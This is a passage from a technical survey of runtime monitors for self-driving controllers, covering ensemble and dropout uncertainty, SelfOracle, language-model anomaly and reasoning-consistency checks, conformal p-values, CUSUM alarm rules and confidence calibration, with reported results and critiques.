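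The results were less consistent in the Udacity simulator. The mirrored image caught 54% of failures in bad weather and 43% of those with faulty controllers. The contrast version caught 17% and 88%, respectively. SelfOracle's variational autoencoder caught 100% and 79%, with a similar false-alarm rate. An engineer would therefore need to know which kind of failure to expect before choosing an alteration, and might still do better with SelfOracle.

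A controller can pass the test and still steer incorrectly. A broken controller that always steers straight ahead would get a perfect score from MarMot, because a steering angle of zero stays zero when mirrored. On public roads, mirroring the image also moves oncoming traffic to the other side of a two-way street, so a controller trained where people drive on the right may react strangely to the mirrored image while driving the real street well.

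### Agreeing on the same mistake

Ensembles and dropout measure only part of the steering error. If y is the correct command, then

(1/N) Σ (fₙ(x) − y)² = (μ − y)² + σ²

The left side is the networks' average squared error. On the right, σ² is their disagreement, and the other term is the squared error of their mean. The monitor can compute only the disagreement, because the error of the mean depends on y. In the first example, the five networks' steering angles averaged 2 degrees with a variance of 0.02. If the bend required 8 degrees, the disagreement would still be 0.02, but the squared error of the mean would be 36.

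Networks trained on the same data can easily make the same error, such as missing a fallen tree. Training can also hide a conflict in the data. Suppose human drivers passed an obstacle half the time on the left and half on the right. The command with the lowest mean squared error is the average, which is straight ahead. The networks may then all learn to drive straight at the obstacle, so their outputs will agree. A network that chooses among steering intervals can avoid this problem because it can assign probability to both sides.

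When the rover's surroundings changed, the ensemble caught only two of the 18 failures, and Monte Carlo dropout caught none. Dropout may do worse because all of its passes use the same trained weights.

Ensemble results in the Udacity simulator also differ sharply between two studies. On largely the same recordings, ensembles caught 22% of the failures with faulty controllers in Ayerdi's MarMot study and over 90% in Grewal's. The monitors' different thresholds cannot fully explain this gap, because Ayerdi's ensemble also had an AUROC of only 0.419, and AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

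The choice of networks may have mattered more. Grewal and colleagues kept only networks that could drive several laps without a mistake, so their ensemble compared good networks with one another while a faulty controller steered. Ayerdi and colleagues built each ensemble from networks with the same fault as the controller, which could therefore repeat its mistakes. If this is the reason, Grewal's high score for faulty controllers partly comes from using better networks as monitors, and a developer unaware of the fault would not have those networks.

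Disagreement can also be harmless. *Evaluating the Robustness of Uncertainty Quantification-Based Misbehavior Predictors for Autonomous Driving Systems* points out that a controller is often uncertain but correct. At a wide junction, for example, several steering angles may be equally safe.

### A second opinion from outside

One remedy is to compare the controller with a system built by someone else. In *Arguing Machines* (2017), Fridman and colleagues compared Tesla's Autopilot with their own steering network, which ran in real time on a small computer installed in a Model S. A large display showed both systems' steering commands and notified the driver when they disagreed. The monitor needed only Autopilot's commands, not its code or internal features.

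Systems with different designs and training data are less likely to share a blind spot, though both may still struggle with an unusual road. A disagreement also doesn't show which system is wrong. In the Tesla, the driver had to decide, but a driverless car would need another way to do so. The demonstration on public roads shows that the comparison is practical, but not how many dangerous errors it would miss.

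Another remedy is to add a novelty score. *REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) checks a motion planner's input and output together. It compares the scene with the training data and measures the uncertainty of the planned path. It identifies unsafe combinations of input and output that earlier methods overlooked.

The benefit of using both scores is clearest when the scene is new but the networks agree, as with a fallen tree. Uncertainty alone would raise no alarm, but a novelty score might. At a confusing but familiar junction, only the uncertainty is high. If a car turns too late into an ordinary bend and every network gives the same command, both scores stay low despite the error.

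## Checking the car's action against what the scene calls for

Novelty and uncertainty scores can both miss a late turn into an ordinary bend, because neither depends on the correct action. Novelty scores also have trouble with strange scenes. If a billboard beside a motorway shows a stop sign, one car might drive past it while another brakes to a halt in the fast lane. Only the second car misbehaves, but both cameras record the same billboard, so the novelty score is the same until the cars react.

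A monitor can tell the two cars apart by comparing each car's motion or planned path with an estimate of the right action. That estimate can come from a second model that receives the same video, or from the written reasoning that some controllers now produce. Both approaches use language models, which researchers first applied to the simpler task of recognising odd scenes.

### Familiar objects in the wrong place

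*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) studies semantic anomalies, which are unusual combinations of familiar things. In its examples, Tesla's Autopilot disengaged behind a truck carrying unlit traffic lights, and Tesla cars braked suddenly for pictures of stop signs on billboards. The cars arguably detected the objects correctly in both cases, so checking only the object detector might not reveal a problem.

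Twice a second, the monitor used an object detector to turn the camera image into a list of phrases, such as "car on the road", and inserted the list into a prompt for a language model, text-davinci-003. The prompt had the model answer four questions about each object: whether it is common, whether it could influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. One worked example in the prompt was a pedestrian with a bright green balloon, which a car might mistake for a green light.

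Elhafsi and colleagues tested the monitor in the CARLA simulator on 50 anomalies, including billboards, trucks carrying traffic lights, and an elephant in the next lane. They compared it with a Mahalanobis distance in an object detector's features and with SCOD, which measures that detector's uncertainty.

| Monitor | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% |
| Language model with perfect scene descriptions | 100% | 8% |
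| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% |

The language model caught almost twice as many anomalies as the Mahalanobis distance at about the same false-alarm rate. However, the scoring was generous, because a single alarm at any moment while an anomaly was visible counted as catching it, whereas the false-alarm rate was calculated per observation. In the drives with anomalies, the language model's false-alarm rate was 12%. Random alarms at that rate would catch an anomaly that stayed in view for five seconds about 72% of the time.

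The monitor also caught only 9% of the object detector's mistakes, with false alarms in 42% of the error-free observations. SCOD caught 80%, with false alarms in 46%. The two therefore work better together than as replacements for each other.

The simulated car followed hand-written rules, so Elhafsi and colleagues used a robot arm to test the idea on a learned controller. The arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls while another object lay on the table. The monitor flagged 86% of scenes where this object resembled a block or bowl, and only 16% of the others. But within the lookalike scenes, its alarms did not predict when the arm would fail: it flagged 83% of failed attempts and 90% of successful ones.

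Later work improved the recognition of odd scenes. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses vision-language models, which accept images directly, to describe a scene in a fixed structure and then check it for contradictions. It applies the method to about 10,000 real images. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) pairs a fast anomaly detector with a slower language model that assesses whether the anomaly matters for safety. Neither method checks whether the car is responding correctly.

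### Predicting the right action before the car reacts

*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) applies the label "anomaly" to a combination of scene and action. Stopping for a picture of a stop sign is an anomaly, but driving past it is normal. Driving over a fire hose lying across the lane is also an anomaly, since the normal action is to stop.

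The monitor works in two stages. In the first, a vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B, receives 2.5 seconds of video and chooses the action that the scene requires: continue, slow, stop or wait. The video ends 2.5 seconds before the end of the clip, so the model receives only the first half of a typical five-second clip. If the video also showed the car braking, the model might take that as evidence that the car had to brake.

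InternVL3.5, one of the other models tested, may have done this. It chose the correct action in 22 of 72 clips when shown the early video and in 39 when shown the full clip. The extra video made almost no difference for the Qwen models.

In the second stage, another network estimates the car's speed and heading from the whole clip, and a program reduces them to one of five descriptions. With ê for the required action and c for the observed motion, the monitor raises an alarm if

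c ∉ M(ê)

where M(ê) is the set of motions compatible with that action:

| Required action | Compatible motion |
|---|---|
| Continue or slow | Continued, slowed |
| Stop | Stopped, waited |
| Wait | Waited |

The rule is coarse. A car that keeps its speed when it should slow down for a flooded road raises no alarm, because the rule treats continuing and slowing as equivalent. The fifth description, "moved off", is not compatible with anything in the table, so a car that pulls away correctly would still raise an alarm.

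The vision-language model applies this rule itself, and it did so correctly in 180 of the 181 clips for which it had chosen an acceptable action. It did better when the motion was described in words. On a set of 80 clips, it judged 67 correctly from a sentence describing the motion, but only 54 from a list of speeds and headings. Nearly all of the remaining difficulty is in the first stage.

### What 235 generated clips can show

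Dangerous reactions to rare scenes are hard to film, so Adejumo and colleagues generated their videos with NVIDIA's Cosmos 3. They wrote 112 scenarios, 42 of them derived from real incidents, each with a right and a wrong reaction. The main test used 235 clips from 15 families of scenarios, and 110 of the clips showed a wrong reaction. For comparison, they also had the same vision-language model judge each full clip in a single stage, without the motion estimates or the rule.

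| Measure | Two stages | Single stage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| Recall (wrong reactions caught) | 0.773 | 0.536 |
| Specificity (right reactions without an alarm) | 0.880 | 0.928 |

The two-stage monitor caught 85 wrong reactions instead of 59, but raised 15 false alarms instead of 9. Adejumo and colleagues broke down the results by type of error for a version in which people had marked the best moment to end the early video. This version had a similar overall accuracy of 82.1%. It caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a billboard, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are usually more dangerous.

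The prompt may explain part of the success with billboards, because it warned the model to distinguish physical hazards from pictures of them. Adejumo and colleagues chose this warning from more than 30 wordings by testing them on the same 235 clips. Even with the warning, one family of mural scenarios accounted for half of that version's errors.

Generated videos also don't show how the monitor would do on real roads. Reviewers discarded clips in which the estimated motion didn't match the intended action, so the second stage received unusually clean data. The clips with right and wrong reactions were generated separately and may differ in ways other than the reaction. Testing on scenes similar to the training data can also overstate accuracy. After further training, a model reached 93.6% accuracy when variants of the same scenes appeared in both training and test data, but only about 73%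 when the test scenes came from groups it had not been trained on.

The monitor took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor. Even on a faster computer, it would detect a needless stop only after the car had stopped on the motorway, because it evaluates motion that has already happened. To warn earlier, it would have to check the controller's planned path.

### The controller's reasoning as a specification

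*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) checks paths planned by Alpamayo 1.5, a 10-billion-parameter model that, like its predecessor Alpamayo-R1, outputs a sentence of reasoning before each path. The monitor treats that sentence as a specification and checks whether the path satisfies it.

Checking the car's path against its stated reasoning makes sense only if the reasoning describes a suitable action. Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of reasoning sentences and driving paths in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds scenes from real drives. Annotators called the reasoning reliable if its claims about the scene were true, the action was safe, and the claims justified the action. Fifty of the 150 sentences failed, 43 of them because they contained a false or unsupported claim about the scene. In one case, a vehicle described as ahead was actually in the next lane.

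The reasoning was reliable in 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping and 40 of 52 cases of following another vehicle, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes and 3 of 8 cases of yielding. The specification is therefore weakest for manoeuvres that require judging lanes and gaps.

In 26 of the 100 pairs with reliable reasoning, the path contradicted or failed to carry out the stated action. Yu and colleagues tested their monitors only on these 100 pairs. On the road, a monitor would first have to identify unreliable reasoning automatically, which none of theirs could do.

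### Why the monitor needs to know where the lane goes

The simplest monitor converted both the sentence and the path into actions from a fixed list and checked whether they matched. It caught 9 of the 26 inconsistencies and raised 13 false alarms on the 74 consistent pairs. The other monitors passed the sentence and the path to a judge, a model that scored their agreement from 1 to 5, and raised an alarm if the score was 1 or 2.

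Coordinates alone can mislead the judge. In one scene, the reasoning was "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane", and the car did move left within its lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But because the road curved right, the planned path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, which seems to contradict the reasoning.

To supply this information, the lane-aware monitor takes possible routes from a detailed map and selects the one closest to the planned path:

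route = arg min over j of Σₖ eₖⱼ²

Here eₖⱼ is the sideways distance of waypoint k from the centre of route j. The judge then receives each waypoint's distance from the chosen route along with the original coordinates. The table shows the results with and without lane information.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | False alarms (of 74) | Median time with lane information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55% → 84% | 69% → 81% | 15 → 4 | Not measured |
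| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54% → 75% | 73% → 81% | 16 → 7 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 44% → 59% | 85% → 88% | 28 → 16 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 43% → 51% | 81% → 88% | 28 → 22 | 0.10 s |

Lane information helped every judge, mainly by removing false alarms on bends. With it, the small Qwen model reached an F₁ score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.71, compared with 0.61 for Opus given only coordinates. Yu and colleagues also adapted the scoring instructions and examples to the lane information, so the lane data may not account for the whole gain.

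Some errors remained because the judges read the text too literally. Qwen rejected a "stop" because the car was still creeping forward at a few centimetres per second. The judges also had no data on other vehicles, so they had to guess from the car's own speed whether it was keeping its distance.

Speed is also an obstacle, because Alpamayo produces a new plan every 0.1 seconds. Jev, which outputs probabilities for the possible answers instead of generating text, roughly kept up but raised false alarms on 30% of the consistent pairs. DeepSeek was more accurate but could check only about one plan in 38. Checking every plan may be unnecessary, since successive plans overlap, but Yu and colleagues did not establish how often a check is needed.

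### A direct comparison with SelfOracle

An inconsistent path can still be safe, so annotators also judged whether each of the 100 paths would create a hazard if the car followed it. They found 9 unsafe paths, 7 of which were inconsistent with the reasoning. Overall, 27% of the inconsistent paths were unsafe, compared with 3% of the consistent ones.

Yu and colleagues compared their monitors with SelfOracle, using both its simple and its variational autoencoder. They also included a time-headway monitor, which raises an alarm if another road user is inside the area the car could reach within two seconds. Because they had only 9 unsafe paths, they picked 15 more from hazardous or unusual scenes.

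| Monitor | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | False alarms (of 91 safe paths) | Further unsafe paths flagged (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle, simple autoencoder | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| SelfOracle, variational autoencoder | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Time headway | 4 | 33 | 4 |
| Action matching, no judge | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| Lane-aware, Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | 7 |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7 | 21 | 7 |
| Lane-aware, Qwen3.5-4B | 7 | 32 | 8 |
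| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 7 | 38 | 10 |

With Opus, the lane-aware monitor caught more than twice as many of the 9 unsafe paths as SelfOracle's simple autoencoder and raised about as many false alarms. This fits how the methods differ, since SelfOracle scores the camera image, and a controller can plan a bad path through an ordinary scene. But 18 of the lane-aware monitor's 25 alarms were on safe paths.

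The sample is too small to measure the gap. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 70% for 3 of 9, and from about 40% to 97% for 7 of 9. The additional 15 cases show the same pattern, but they include no safe paths, so they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. Annotators also agreed less often there, with a second annotator agreeing with the reliability label in only 13 of the 19 candidate cases.

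SelfOracle was also used outside the setting it was designed for. It was originally tested on predicting crashes in worsening weather, but here it was tested on detecting whether a single planned path was unsafe. Yu and colleagues adapted the published code to AlpaSim and trained the autoencoders on 125,969 images from 630 other scenes. They kept the original method of setting the threshold, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. However, AlpaSim's images develop visual faults when the car leaves the recorded route, which raises the reconstruction error. Some correct alarms could therefore have been caused by these faults.

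The selection of cases may also have favoured the consistency monitors. The comparison left out the 50 pairs with unreliable reasoning, which contained another 8 unsafe paths. In most of those pairs the controller had described the scene wrongly, and some of the scenes may have been unfamiliar enough to trigger a novelty alarm. None of the alarms in the comparison changed how the car drove. The comparison is good evidence that SelfOracle can miss bad plans in scenes that the controller describes correctly, but weaker evidence about which monitor would prevent more crashes.

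### When the reasoning and the path agree

A consistency monitor cannot catch a mistake that appears in both the stated reasoning and the planned path. If the controller fails to detect a fallen tree, it may output "keep lane since the road is clear" and a matching path that runs straight into the tree. Two of the 9 unsafe paths and 5 of the 15 additional ones were consistent with their reasoning.

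Agreement also doesn't show that the reasoning affects the path. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the reasoning while leaving the other inputs unchanged. ORION, another driving model that produces text, normally had a closer match between its text and its actions than Alpamayo did. But when a passage that made ORION's car slow down had its words shuffled, the effect stayed almost the same, and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect.

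Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the inserted text. On an empty road, text about a car ahead made it travel 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it would have without the text. These tests used CARLA's artificial images, which differ from Alpamayo's training data. The model may rely on text more than usual when the images are unfamiliar, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of the effect as an upper bound.

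In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) found a weaker link between reasoning and action on recordings of real driving. Reversing or replacing the decision in Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning moved the path at most 19.5% as much as blanking the cameras did. The path ended on the stated side, left or right, in only 71 of 155 scenes. However, they judged the side from the path's endpoint without lane information, which would count the nudge around the trash bin as a contradiction, so the true agreement is probably higher.

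The monitor can still be useful when the link between reasoning and path is weak, because reasoning that correctly describes the required action can expose a bad path even if it didn't influence that path. A very strong link could make the monitor less useful, because a path that always follows the reasoning never contradicts it, and the only errors left are in the reasoning itself. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks every step, from the claims about the scene to the final action.

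Changes in the reasoning may provide another warning. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added noise, fog or lighting changes to the images from 1,996 recorded scenes and ran Alpamayo R1 on both versions. On average, the path shifted 5.3 times as much when the reasoning changed, even by one word, as when it stayed the same (21.8 against 4.1 metres, apparently summed over all 64 waypoints).

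A larger shift did not always mean worse driving. Darkening the images changed the reasoning in 39% of scenes but raised the average path error by only 0.05 metres. The experiment compared each disturbed image with a clean copy of the same scene. A car in real fog has no clean copy, so a monitor would need to add its own disturbances to the camera image and run the controller again. One run took 8 to 15 seconds in these tests.

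## From score to alarm: thresholds, time and false-alarm guarantees

A monitor scores every frame or plan and needs a rule for when those scores justify an alarm. A poor rule can make a good score ineffective, as the recurrent network's overly high threshold did in the SelfOracle tests.

### Waiting for more evidence

The simplest rule raises an alarm when a single score exceeds a fixed quantile of the nominal scores, such as the 99th percentile. SelfOracle computes this threshold from a fitted gamma distribution. If the monitor tests each frame separately, even a 1% false-alarm rate means a false alarm every few seconds, so practical monitors combine several frames.

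Smoothing compares the average of the last few scores with a threshold. A counting rule requires, for example, that three of the last ten scores exceed the threshold. One wild score can push an average over the limit but adds only one to a count. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + s(t) − δ)

Here s(t) is the newest score and δ is an allowance set above the average nominal score. The monitor raises an alarm when the running total S passes a threshold τ. In nominal driving, S keeps falling back to zero. After a lasting change, it climbs frame by frame, even if no single score is unusually high.

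Waiting for more frames reduces false alarms but delays the correct ones. For an illustration, suppose that nominal scores are independent of one another and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A change in the scene then raises the mean to 2. At 30 frames per second, the rules would perform roughly as follows:

| Rule | Delay after the change | Time between false alarms |
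|---|---|---|
| One score above 2.33 | 3 frames | 3 seconds |
| Three of the last ten scores above 2.33 | 8 frames | 17 minutes |
| Average of the last ten scores above 1.5 | 8 frames | Over 8 hours |
| CUSUM with δ = 1, τ = 2 | 3 frames | 9 seconds |
| CUSUM with δ = 1, τ = 5 | 6 frames | 1 hour |
| CUSUM with δ = 1, τ = 8 | 9 frames | 400 hours |

If frames were independent, raising the CUSUM threshold from 5 to 8 would add about three frames of delay and make false alarms about 400 times rarer. This tradeoff is much worse for real scores because consecutive frames are correlated. A shadow that raises the score in one frame also raises it in the next dozen, so averaging removes less of the noise.

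Combining frames also helps little if the score separates failures from safe driving poorly. *TRIM* (2026) monitors a 3D object detector, not a driving controller. Its best version had a false-alarm rate of 23.9% when the threshold was set to catch 50% of failures, 64.2% when set to catch 90%, and 75.9% when set to catch 95%. In a separate comparison, also with 95% of failures caught, using eight frames instead of one lowered the false-alarm rate only from 82.6% to 77.4%.

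### A p-value for every frame

A fitted curve like SelfOracle's gives the intended false-alarm rate only if it has the right shape. Conformal anomaly detection avoids this assumption by comparing each new score with stored scores. Cai and Koutsoukos applied this method to driving in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) and extended the work in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (2022).

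The method needs some nominal images that the scoring network did not train on, called the calibration set. Engineers compute the novelty score αᵢ of each calibration image in advance. During the drive, the monitor computes the score α of the current image and then its p-value:

p = (number of calibration images with αᵢ ≥ α) / n

where n is the size of the calibration set. If 20 of 2,040 calibration images score at least as high as the current one, p is about 0.01.

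The guarantee requires the new image and the calibration images to be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so a p-value below 0.01 occurs with a probability of about 1% at most. This holds for any scoring network and any distribution of scores. (The exact version adds 1 to the top and bottom of the fraction, to count the new image itself. Without this, p can be zero.)

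The guarantee limits only false alarms. A monitor that scored images with random numbers would satisfy it, even though it could not tell novel images from familiar ones. The guarantee also applies to each frame separately, not to a whole drive.

### Multiplying the evidence

To combine frames, the monitor starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it, at each frame, by

b · p^(b−1)

where b is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With b = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the total unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, so three such frames in a row take it from 1 to 125.

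If the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the factor averages 1. The total is then a martingale, like a gambler's money in a fair game. It can grow by luck, but the probability that it ever reaches 125 is at most 1 in 125, however long the car drives. A large total is therefore evidence that the data have changed, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains.

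The choice of b affects how quickly the total grows, and the best value depends on p-values that nobody knows in advance. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore averaged the total over all values of b from 0 to 1:

M = ∫₀¹ Πₖ b · pₖ^(b−1) db

where the product runs over the p-values pₖ. For three p-values of 0.01, M is about 165.

A total that runs for the whole drive has a serious drawback: it shrinks during familiar driving and then recovers slowly when novel frames arrive. The factor applied at each familiar frame averages 1 only because rare small p-values produce large factors. With b = 0.5, a typical familiar frame shrinks the total by about 18%. After 1,000 familiar frames, or 50 seconds at 20 frames per second, the total is around 10⁻⁸⁴. If every frame then had a p-value of 0.01, the total would need about 120 frames, or six seconds, to return to 1.

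A conformal version of CUSUM compares the total with its lowest earlier value, so past losses no longer count. This also changes the guarantee. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews results that limit the probability of a false alarm for some rules and the frequency of false alarms for others. *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) confirms that the conformal CUSUM keeps its guarantee exactly, provided that the data are exchangeable in nominal conditions. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) measures how quickly such rules detect a change, though it uses data on wine quality rather than driving.

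### Why video breaks the guarantee

Successive video frames are not exchangeable, because they show nearly the same scene and shuffling them would produce a sequence that no camera could record. Suppose a familiar road contains a sign that the monitor's autoencoder redraws badly, so every frame showing the sign gets a p-value of 0.01. At 20 frames per second, the monitor treats one second of the sign as 20 independent pieces of evidence, and the total grows by a factor of 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion.

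Cai and Koutsoukos tried two ways around this. The first uses a variational autoencoder and treats each frame separately. It makes several random copies of each image, as the monitor of Amini and colleagues does, and computes a p-value from each copy's reconstruction error. It then uses these p-values to compute a new M for each frame. A CUSUM adds up log M − δ over time, with the logarithm used because M can become enormous.

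Their 2020 paper argued that the p-values from one frame are independent and evenly spread, as the guarantee requires. The 2022 paper withdrew this claim because all the copies depend on the same input image. Ten copies of a badly drawn sign will all be bad, so the method still counts the same evidence ten times.

The other approach, deep support vector data description (SVDD), trains a network to map nominal images as close as possible to a single point, then scores each image by its squared distance from that point. The detector computes M from the last few frames and raises an alarm when log M passes a threshold. To choose the number of frames, Cai and Koutsoukos measured the correlation between scores at different times. In one test, the average correlation fell below 0.1 for windows longer than nine frames, so they used ten. But neighbouring frames in such a window can still be strongly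 correlated, and Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that their p-values may not be independent.

Neither approach therefore keeps the mathematical guarantee. The researchers searched for thresholds that gave few false alarms and short delays, so the low false-alarm counts below are measurements that conformal theory does not guarantee.

### Braking, painted lines and real roads

In the main test, run in the CARLA simulator, a car approached a stationary vehicle from about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 kilometres per hour. One network estimated the distance from camera images, and a learned controller used the estimate to brake. The networks had trained with the simulator's rain setting between 0 and 20 out of 100. The rain increased beyond 20 in 92 of the 200 test runs and stayed within the training range in the other 108.

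The real-world test used recordings from Ford vehicles. The training images came from a drive on motorways and bridges in cloudy weather, and the novel ones from a sunny residential area. The table shows some of the results obtained without saliency maps, which are described below.

| Test | Method | False alarms | Missed | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | Autoencoder, 10 copies | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.93 s |
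| Braking | SVDD, 10 frames, threshold 12 | 1 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.72 s |
| Braking | SVDD, 10 frames, threshold 14 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.89 s |
| Ford recordings | Autoencoder, 10 copies | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1.54 s |
| Ford recordings | SVDD, 10 frames, threshold 4 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1.52 s |

The higher SVDD threshold removed the one false alarm in the braking test and added 0.17 seconds of delay. The CUSUM also helped the autoencoder considerably, because the values of M for familiar and novel frames overlapped by about 32% and a threshold on M alone would have raised many false alarms. In one familiar run, a speed limit sign briefly produced small p-values, but M dropped again once the car had passed the sign.

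These are excellent results, but they cover very little driving. If each familiar braking run lasted about seven seconds, like the one the paper describes in detail, the 108 runs total about 13 minutes. Even with no false alarms in that time, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 14 an hour (at 95% confidence). For the 50 familiar Ford recordings of 20 seconds each, the corresponding limit is about 11 an hour. The researchers also appear to have chosen the thresholds using the same runs they report, which would make the true rates higher still.

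The paper measures the delays from when the rain setting passed 20, not from when the car was in danger. At 97 kilometres per hour, a car travels 25 metres in 0.93 seconds. In one run with heavy rain, the error in the distance estimate eventually reached almost 9 metres, and the car hit the stationary vehicle. The paper does not report how many of the 92 novel runs ended in a collision, so the test shows how well the monitor detects rain but not how well it predicts crashes.

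In a third test, the researchers painted black lines on a simulated road to lure a learned controller off course. The monitor detected the lines in all 105 drives, but the car crashed in only 69, so about a third of the alarms would have been false if treated as crash predictions.

To tie the score more closely to the controller, the 2022 paper also tested giving more weight to errors at influential pixels, using saliency maps, which are heatmaps similar to ThirdEye's attention maps. In the braking test with ten copies, this lengthened the autoencoder's delay from 18.7 to 23.4 frames. Cai and Koutsoukos consider the longer delay reasonable because rain just above the training range hardly affects the distance estimate.

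The SVDD method took about 2 milliseconds per frame. The autoencoder took 31 milliseconds with ten copies and 65 with twenty. With twenty copies, it would be too slow for the braking test, where a new frame arrived every 50 milliseconds, although the paper describes the method as fast enough for real time.

### Alarms per hour

A low false-alarm rate per window can still produce frequent false alarms. Stocco, Weiss, Calzana and Tonella scored SelfOracle on three-second windows, or 1,200 windows an hour. With DAVE-2, the nominal rate of 4.2% at the looser threshold therefore means about 50 false alarms an hour, and the rate of 0.3% at the stricter threshold means about 4.

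Rare failures make the problem worse. As an illustration, suppose that one window in 10,000 comes shortly before a failure, or about one every eight hours of driving. At the stricter threshold, SelfOracle caught 55% of DAVE-2's misbehaviours. In 10,000 windows, one would then expect 0.55 correct alarms and 30 false ones:

precision = 0.55 / (0.55 + 30) ≈ 2%

Only about one alarm in 55 would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the monitor could raise only one false alarm every 15 hours. These assumptions are favourable, because the 0.3% comes from simulated tracks in the same weather as the training data, and a car that failed every eight hours would be far too dangerous for public roads.

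The same effect can make a monitor look much better in a test full of dangerous situations. RiskMonitor, from *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), uses a planner's internal features and predictions to estimate whether its planned path will cause a collision. With a threshold that caught half of the collisions, its precision was 95.0% in a simulator where 50.4% of the samples were collisions. On recordings of real driving, where collisions were much rarer, precision was between 46.5% and 63.1%, depending on the planner.

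The simulator result implies a false-alarm rate of about 2.7%. If collisions occurred in one sample in 10,000 and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, precision would drop from 95% to about 0.2%. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the fallback, since easing off the accelerator is much less disruptive than an emergency stop.

### Correcting a safety prediction

A novelty score can also adjust another network's confidence instead of triggering an alarm directly. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a network that estimates, from one camera image, the probability that a car will be safely on the track a given number of frames later. Such networks are often overconfident in unfamiliar conditions. In the dark, for example, cars given a 95% chance of being safe may be safe far less than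 95% of the time.

The correction moves the estimate p towards 50% as the scene becomes less familiar:

p′ = sigmoid(logit(p) / T), with T = T₀ exp(uρ + vd)

Here logit(p) is log[p/(1 − p)], and sigmoid is its inverse. T is the temperature, and T₀ is its value in familiar conditions. The score ρ comes from an autoencoder's reconstruction error, averaged over the last 100 frames. It is 0 at or below the nominal average and reaches 1 at two standard deviations above it. The score d measures unusual steering patterns and uncertainty in a world model's predictions. The weights u and v set how strongly the two scores act.

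An estimated 95% chance of staying safe is unchanged at a temperature of 1, but falls to 81% at a temperature of 2 and 68% at 4. The correction never takes it below 50%, so a system that raises an alarm only below 50% would respond the same way without the correction. The correction also makes warnings less certain. An estimated 5% chance of staying safe rises to 32% at a temperature of 4, only because the scene is unfamiliar.

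Mao and colleagues tested the method on a DonkeyCar, a small self-driving model car, on an indoor track about 20 metres long. They fitted the weights on artificial disturbances such as fog and pixelation, then tested the method on different ones: darkness, blur, noise in the steering and throttle commands, and delayed or frozen images. An overhead camera measured the car's distance from the centre of the track, which served as the ground truth.

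The main measure was the expected calibration error. It groups predictions with similar confidence, takes the difference between their average confidence and the share that came true, and averages these differences over all groups. If the car stayed safe in 70% of the cases where the network predicted a 90% chance of safety, that group's error is 0.2.

| Method | Darkness | Blur | Noisy commands | Delayed images | Average |
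|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.365 | 0.221 | 0.251 | 0.259 | 0.274 |
| Same temperature for every scene | 0.305 | 0.166 | 0.194 | 0.206 | 0.218 |
| Best earlier method | 0.266 | 0.136 | 0.152 | 0.181 | 0.184 |
| Average over nine versions of the image | 0.253 | 0.114 | 0.121 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| The same, with ρ | 0.162 | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.128 | 0.116 |
| The same, with ρ and d | 0.165 | 0.098 | 0.076 | 0.127 | 0.116 |

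The full method's average error was 37% lower than that of the best earlier method. Part of the gain came from running the safety network on the original image and eight slightly altered versions, then averaging the results. Most of the rest came from the reconstruction error. The score d added almost nothing, even when the fault was in the steering. Mao and colleagues explain that a steering fault soon pushes the car off its usual path, and the camera images then look unfamiliar.

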